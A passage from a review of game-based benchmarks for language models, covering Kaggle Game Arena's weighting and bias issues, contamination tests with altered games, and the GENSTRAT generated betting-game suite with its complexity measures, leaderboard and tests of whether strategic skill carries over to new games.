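The combined leaderboard fits one rating per model to all ten games and gives each game the same total weight, so a game with many matches can't dominate. But it does not correct for games that resemble each other. The five board games make up half of the weight, and adding a sixth would shift the ranking further towards models that are good at board games. This is the copying problem again, applied to games instead of models or prompts. It could matter a great deal for a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which was first in chess and eighth in poker.

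To describe what the suite covers, 15 AI researchers who were not authors of the paper rated how much each game requires six abilities, such as search, reasoning about uncertainty and use of language. They skipped games they didn't know, so one game had only three raters. Their agreement was fairly good (0.745, where 1 is perfect). These ratings are a sounder basis for skill labels than the designers' own judgement, but agreement among experts does not show that models that score well in one "search" game also tend to score well in another.

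### What shared arenas leave open

An arena ranks its entrants under its own conditions. When GPT-5.2 beats Gemini 3 Pro in Kaggle's poker, both models have had the same prompt, opponents and number of hands. A reader still can't tell from the score how the result would change with another prompt, or whether poker matters more than other games.

Providers also withdraw old models, and new models can then be compared with them only through models that played both. Plomecka and colleagues keep the scale steady by fixing the average rating of models that have not changed, which works as long as enough of them remain. The frozen opponents from MindGames are small open models, so they should stay available for longer. But once every new model beats them nearly every time, results against them won't show which strong models are better.

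Cost limits how many models and games an arena can include. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so playing 40 games of chess per pair takes 2,200 games, and 20 models would need 7,600. The average turn in the ten-game suite costs about 8 cents. At that price, a game of 40 moves per side would cost roughly $6, and the 2,200 games about $14,000. Pechon-Elkins and Chun paid far less, but their games were shorter and their models cheaper.

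Google is in an awkward position in Kaggle Game Arena because it chose the games, wrote the prompts and enters its own models. Gemini 3 Pro played the test games that the developers used to balance Werewolf, and it then came first in Werewolf. MAgIC had a similar problem because it used GPT-4 to balance its party games. Gemini 3 Pro's poor result in poker is evidence against simple favouritism. The code, prompts and game records are public, so rivals can check the scores, though they can't check the choice of games in the same way.

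Finally, an arena for bare models can't show whether a prompting method works. Game Arena uses one prompt per game, so a method such as K-Level Reasoning can't be entered. MindGames accepts any agent, but its entries differ in model, training, prompts and code all at once, so a win can't be credited to any one of these. TextArena is the closest to a suitable test of methods, because it accepts community submissions and asks researchers to enter variants under separate names. Researchers could enter one model with and without each of the five methods that earlier papers tested on their own games. All the entries would face the same opponents, and the difference in results with and without a method would measure what it adds.

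## Newly generated games, and whether skill carries over

Shared arenas test every model under the same conditions, but they reuse a fixed set of games. The best models eventually reach the top score (saturation), and the training data already contains strategy guides for well-known games (contamination). Researchers can avoid both problems by generating new games as needed. New games also help show how much the differences between suites matter. If models have one general strategic skill, suites with different games should rank them in roughly the same order.

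### How fixed suites wear out

Some games in a benchmark can become too easy for the strongest models while others remain hard. In Nim and Tic-Tac-Toe, the strongest models that Rada and Lisý tested played so well that the researchers compared only weaker models in detail. The same strong models lost every game of Connect-4.

Contamination is harder to detect, because a model that has memorized a strategy makes the same moves as one that works it out. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) hypothesizes that models mostly retrieve published solutions to textbook games instead of computing them. Researchers can test this by changing a familiar game.

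*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses a changed version of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, though people often reject offers below about a third. In the changed version, a player who rejects gets 40 points, so that player should reject any lower offer. Twelve open models received the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason, rejected offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its cutoff was close to the one people use in the original game.

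Qwen3-32B seems to have answered from memory, but other failures seem to have a different cause. For example, Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned 40. A model can miss a change in payoffs because it recalls the old game or because it ignores payoffs altogether. The experiment is also weak evidence about frontier models, because all twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

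Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, removed the names and stories from the games. The model they tested, Qwen3.5-9B, solved textbook games perfectly. When they showed it only tables of random payoffs for zero-sum games, the best of its four answers came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. A player who always picked the action with the best worst case would have come close in 72%, 74% and 28%.

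Nie and colleagues attribute the gap to recall, but the two tasks also differ in the answers they require. The random games often call for a mixture of actions, which the model had to write as probabilities in a strict format, whereas many textbook games have a single best action. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a valid answer only 8% of the time, so part of the difficulty came from the test harness.

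Rada and Lisý's disguised versions of Tic-Tac-Toe also produced mixed evidence. In one, players claim numbers from 6 to 14 and need three that add up to 30. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named Tic-Tac-Toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries for this version, yet it chose a best move 99% of the time, up from 96% in the ordinary game. GPT-5 nano dropped from 88% to 79%, and the open model GPT-OSS 120B from 90% to 78%. Contamination therefore seems to help some models more than others, so researchers can't correct for it by lowering every score by the same amount.

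GameBench's obscure games and TMGBench's new stories reduce the problem, but both suites are still fixed lists that later training data can absorb.

### From a seed to a betting game

Shadarevian and colleagues built GENSTRAT to generate as many new games as a researcher wants. The games are all two-player, zero-sum betting games with hidden cards, of which Kuhn poker is one of the simplest.

Each game starts from a seed, a whole number that determines all the random choices. The generator chooses the deck, the hand size, the betting order, and a series of phases such as bets, auctions, secret simultaneous choices and peeks at hidden cards. It also chooses conditions that determine whether a phase takes place. Each component has its own text, and the generator joins these texts into a rulebook. The same seed and settings always reproduce the same game.

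Random combinations often make bad games, so the program plays each one 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it in any of these cases:

- The players make more than ten moves each on average.
- One seat wins more than 65% of the games that have a winner.
- More than 40% of the conditions are nearly always true or nearly always false.
- More than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of games.
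- Some part of the rules can never take effect.

Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 of these for the benchmark by repeatedly adding the game that differed most from those already chosen, based on six rough measures of complexity. The 50 games therefore cover a wide range, but they include a higher share of unusual games than a random sample would.

In the game generated from seed 4643, for example, the deck has eight cards, the 10, Jack, Queen and King of two suits. Two players, Alice and Bob, each start with 10 chips, put 3 into the pot and get three cards. Certain hands give their holder a secret role and a look at one of the opponent's cards.

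A first round of betting follows. Each player may then peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of paying a chip. Both draw another card, and whoever has more chips gets a free peek. A coin flip settles ties. Since the players have equal stacks before the optional peeks, a player who pays for one can give the opponent the free peek.

After a second round of betting, if either player holds a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff, and may lose chips or gain a card as a result. If Alice holds a King, each player may also swap a random card with the other. The higher total of card values wins the pot, with 3 points added for a pair of Jacks and 3 subtracted for each King. A King is worth no more than a 10, and a pair of Jacks (25 points) beats a pair of Queens (24), so a model that plays from its general knowledge of poker will misjudge its hand.

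### Five measures of complexity

Shadarevian and colleagues measured each game's complexity with simulated players rather than language models. Some players moved at random, and others followed the better half of 200 randomly generated strategies.

| Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations a player can face, on a logarithmic scale |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on hidden cards and later play |
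| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison changes from one opponent to another |
| Information | How much a player gains by planning around its own cards |
| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing an action close to the best one |

Temporal contingency turned out to matter most for the results. Suppose a bet earns 3 chips if the game unfolds well and loses 1 if it doesn't, while a check earns 0 either way. If both outcomes are equally likely, the four payoffs have a variance of 2.25, which splits into three parts:

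- 0.25 because betting is better on average
- 1 because one future is better than the other, averaged over the two actions
- 1 because the gap between the actions changes with the future

Temporal contingency is the last part divided by the total, which here is 1/2.25, or 44%. It would be 0 if betting always earned exactly one chip more than checking.

The measure responds to hidden information as well as to the planning ahead that its name suggests. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a one-move bet on an unseen coin flip would get the maximum score.

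### Paired deals and chip margins

Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Nine played in April and May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September. Each match is a single deal, and models have no memory of earlier deals. As in Game Arena's poker, each pair of models plays every deal twice with the seats swapped, which reduces the effect of luck.

The score is the chip margin, the chips one model gains minus the chips the other gains, so a player who wins 3 chips has a margin of 6. If α is a model's strength, the margin between models i and j is

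margin = α_i − α_j + luck

Shadarevian and colleagues choose strengths that add up to zero and best fit all the matches. GPT-6 Astra's strength is +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B's is −2.56, so Astra should win by 3.28 on average. Its actual average margin over Llama was 3.20.

The software plays a random legal move if it can't read a model's answer, but this happened in at most 0.33% of any model's moves. The team also had a model from another company rebuild each game from its rulebook alone, which can reveal mismatches like the one that gave Pechon-Elkins and Chun a wrong equilibrium target. This check caught 66 of the 68 harmful rule changes that the team planted in ten of the games. Together, the team's checks found one real software bug, which affected about 1% of matches, and unclear wording in many rulebooks. When the team repeated matches with corrected versions, no model moved by more than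 one rank.

### The leaderboard

Strengths are in chips per game, with 95% intervals for the full set of games.

| Model | All 50 games | 95% interval | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.72 |
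| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | -0.03 to 0.13 | -0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | -0.14 | -0.22 to -0.06 | -0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | -0.47 | -0.56 to -0.39 | -1.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | -0.55 | -0.64 to -0.47 | -1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | -2.56 | -2.67 to -2.45 | -4.05 |

The September models have wide intervals because each played only three to five opponents. GPT-6 Astra leads, but its interval overlaps those of the next three models.

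A model's strength in any pool depends on which other models are in it. Without Llama, Astra's strength drops from 0.72 to 0.50, but its lead over GPT-5.4 hardly changes (0.08 with Llama, 0.09 without). The gaps between models were much more stable here than in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, where removing weak players changed them.

On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models grows from 3.3 to 5.6 chips, a factor of 1.7. Part of this growth comes from the method, because Shadarevian and colleagues chose the eight games with a composite score whose weights they derived from the models' results. However, the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, a measure that uses no model results, give nearly the same gap (5.2 chips). Larger stakes also contribute. When the payoffs of all games are on the same scale, the gap grows only by a factor of 1.35.

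Newly generated games can also be too easy to separate strong models. In the easiest third of the games, GPT-6 Astra has a strength of -0.03, below Gemma 4 31B's 0.16, because the better models all play these games well. The generator can replace these games with harder ones, which a fixed suite can't do.

Against equilibrium play, the five frontier models broke even on the 27 solved games, but the 95% interval for their average result runs from -0.24 to 0.28 chips per deal, so a small loss is still possible. The researchers could also grade individual moves on 24 of these games. Frontier models gave up no value in 98% of their decisions on the easiest third of games and 93% on the hardest third, while the weakest models' share fell from 89% to 69%. The figures for the hardest third come from only two of its 16 games, because the researchers could not grade moves in the others.

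A model can break even against an equilibrium player without playing the equilibrium itself. Where the equilibrium mixes two actions at random, the strongest models nearly always chose the one it plays more often. When given each situation ten times, GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9% of situations. An opponent who knew this habit could exploit it, but would gain only an estimated 0.02 chips per deal from Astra, compared with 0.13 from the weakest models.

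When the researchers ranked the models by how often they won, ignoring the size of each win, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.77 with the ranking by chip margin. Both rankings used the same matches, so the difference came entirely from the choice of score. Counting wins favours models that win often by small amounts. Chip margin is the better score here because the prompts told models to maximize their expected chips.

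### One strategic skill or several

Shadarevian and colleagues found a common pattern that accounts for 38% of the variation in the models' strengths from game to game. On games where this pattern is strong, the gap between the better and weaker models is wider. The pattern correlates with temporal contingency (0.73).

The 38% does not measure the size of a general strategic skill, because the researchers subtracted each model's average strength before the analysis, and a general skill would show up most clearly in that average. The figure is also only a little above what chance can produce. In 5% of simulations with no common pattern, the first pattern accounted for at least 33%.

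A more direct test compares how much models differ on average with how much each model's results vary from game to game. After a correction for noise, differences between the models' averages account for about 75% of the total variation in strength. Without Llama, which is far behind the other models, the share is about 60%, with an interval from roughly 43% to 88%. This suggests that a general skill exists, but that a model's strength also depends a good deal on the game.

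The researchers also ranked the models on 1,000 random subsets of 12 games. The median rank correlation with the full leaderboard was 0.94, though in one subset out of 20 it was 0.78 or lower. A suite of about a dozen games can therefore give a reasonable ranking. But some agreement is inevitable because the subsets are part of the full set. They also share its prompts, opponents and score, whereas the early suites differed in all three.

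Predicting results on new games is a harder test. The researchers predicted each model's strength on ten new games from the same generator before any matches were played, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results. On ten generated card games without betting, the leaderboard's correlation with the results was 0.83. The researchers then had ten models play six games of other kinds, built with the same software.

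| New game | Type | Rank correlation with the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Card game with secret objectives | 0.88 |
| Declare Race | Card game of timing and bluffing | 0.84 |
| Bargaining | Contract negotiation with messages | 0.82 |
| Board | Board game with a partly hidden map | 0.79 |
| Market | Repeated competition between sellers | 0.78 |
| Market Salad | Card-drafting game | 0.66 |
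| All six combined | | 0.95 |

Knowing only which five models were the stronger half, and guessing the order within each half, would give a correlation of about 0.76 on average. Most of the single-game correlations are close to this. The combined correlation of 0.95 is well above it, so the leaderboard also predicts some of the order within each half. For the five strongest models alone, however, the correlation between the leaderboard and the combined results drops to 0.70. The results are good evidence that strong models stay ahead of weak ones in new games, but weaker evidence about which of two strong models is better.

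General ability could explain the agreement, since a better model may be better at everything. To test this, Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for LMArena's ranking, which is based on human votes. The correlation between the leaderboard and the six new games was still 0.90, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.00. Skill at these games therefore seems at least partly distinct from what voters reward in a chatbot.

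The results also weigh against the idea that frontier models mainly retrieve published solutions, because these games had no published solutions. If familiarity with poker explained the ranking, it should show up most clearly in the games most like Kuhn or Leduc poker, but similarity to poker made no difference after controlling for the five complexity measures.

Strong models did well in different games. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in each of the three card games. Gemma 4 31B did better in games that reward planning around private cards. GPT-6 Astra did badly in one easy three-card game, where it bluffed at close to the equilibrium rate against Llama, which called every time. Astra lost six chips per bluff, while GPT-5.4 did well by expecting few bluffs from its opponents.

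### What kind of reasoning pays off

GENSTRAT's main games seem to reward reasoning about the other player less than they reward planning and judging cards. GENSTRAT used another language model to rate 9,778 samples of the players' reasoning. In games that call for each kind of reasoning, more reasoning about private cards and about future play was associated with higher winnings, but more reasoning about the opponent was not. These are correlations, and some situations may prompt more reasoning than others.

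The tournament's design helps explain the result. Each match lasts only one deal against an unnamed opponent, so a model gets few clues about how its opponent plays. Weaker models lose most of their chips through basic errors, such as calling a bet with a weak hand. Models still benefit from learning an opponent's strategy when they can. In the experiment with written strategy programs, they earned about 0.72 more chips per game when the prompt described the program.

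The games in the main set also involve no talk or cooperation and never have more than two players. The bargaining and market games go somewhat further because both sides can gain, but there are only two of them, with 30 and 36 paired matches. In the negotiation, stronger models claimed a larger share of each deal (0.82), but a model's rank was less closely linked to the joint value of its deals (0.54). The models that are best at winning a larger share are not necessarily the best at finding agreements that benefit both sides.

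### Evidence from other kinds of games

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) covers cooperative, conversational play, which GENSTRAT mostly leaves out. It compares eight open models on dialogue games from clembench, on two large question sets (MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard), and on tests of specific abilities such as working memory, logical reasoning and emotional intelligence.

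Momentè and colleagues found that games separate models better than question sets do. The similarly sized Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had similar scores on the question sets but very different ones on several games. However, they measured separation by the ratio between two models' scores, which tends to be larger on tests where scores are low. For example, a 15-point gap gives a ratio of 4 between scores of 5% and 20%, but only 1.25 between 60% and 75%. MMLU's multiple-choice questions also let a model score well above zero by guessing.

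The second finding bears more directly on whether skill is general. The test of logical reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.93 with MMLU but only 0.33 with Private/Shared, a game about keeping track of what another speaker already knows. The test of emotional intelligence showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.36 with MMLU and 0.98 with Private/Shared. This suggests that dialogue games and question sets draw on different abilities. The evidence is thin, though, because the study covered only eight models, and about four of its 84 correlations would look significant by chance even if none were real. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to newer models that reason at length.

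In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example of a skill that fails to carry over. Their benchmark has 118 arcade-style games, written in a language that makes it easy to add more. They tested nine models on six of the games, with 25 attempts per game. Gemini 3 Flash won 96% of its attempts at Escape and none at Boulder Dash. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, its win rate fell from 68% on computer-generated levels to 4% on levels designed by people, and DeepSeek's reasoning model fell from 56% to 24%. The games are single-player, so they test planning rather than strategic reasoning. But the results show that performance on generated levels can be a poor guide to performance on harder levels of the same game.

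Models may also have the same weaknesses across games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that in repeated two-player games, a larger version of Kuhn poker, and Chameleon, three open models often failed to act on what they had worked out. Simple programs trained to read the models' internal activity usually identified hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models' own statements did. Playing the best move for these internal estimates would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. A weakness this widespread would lower a model's scores in many suites at once, which could explain some of the agreement between them.
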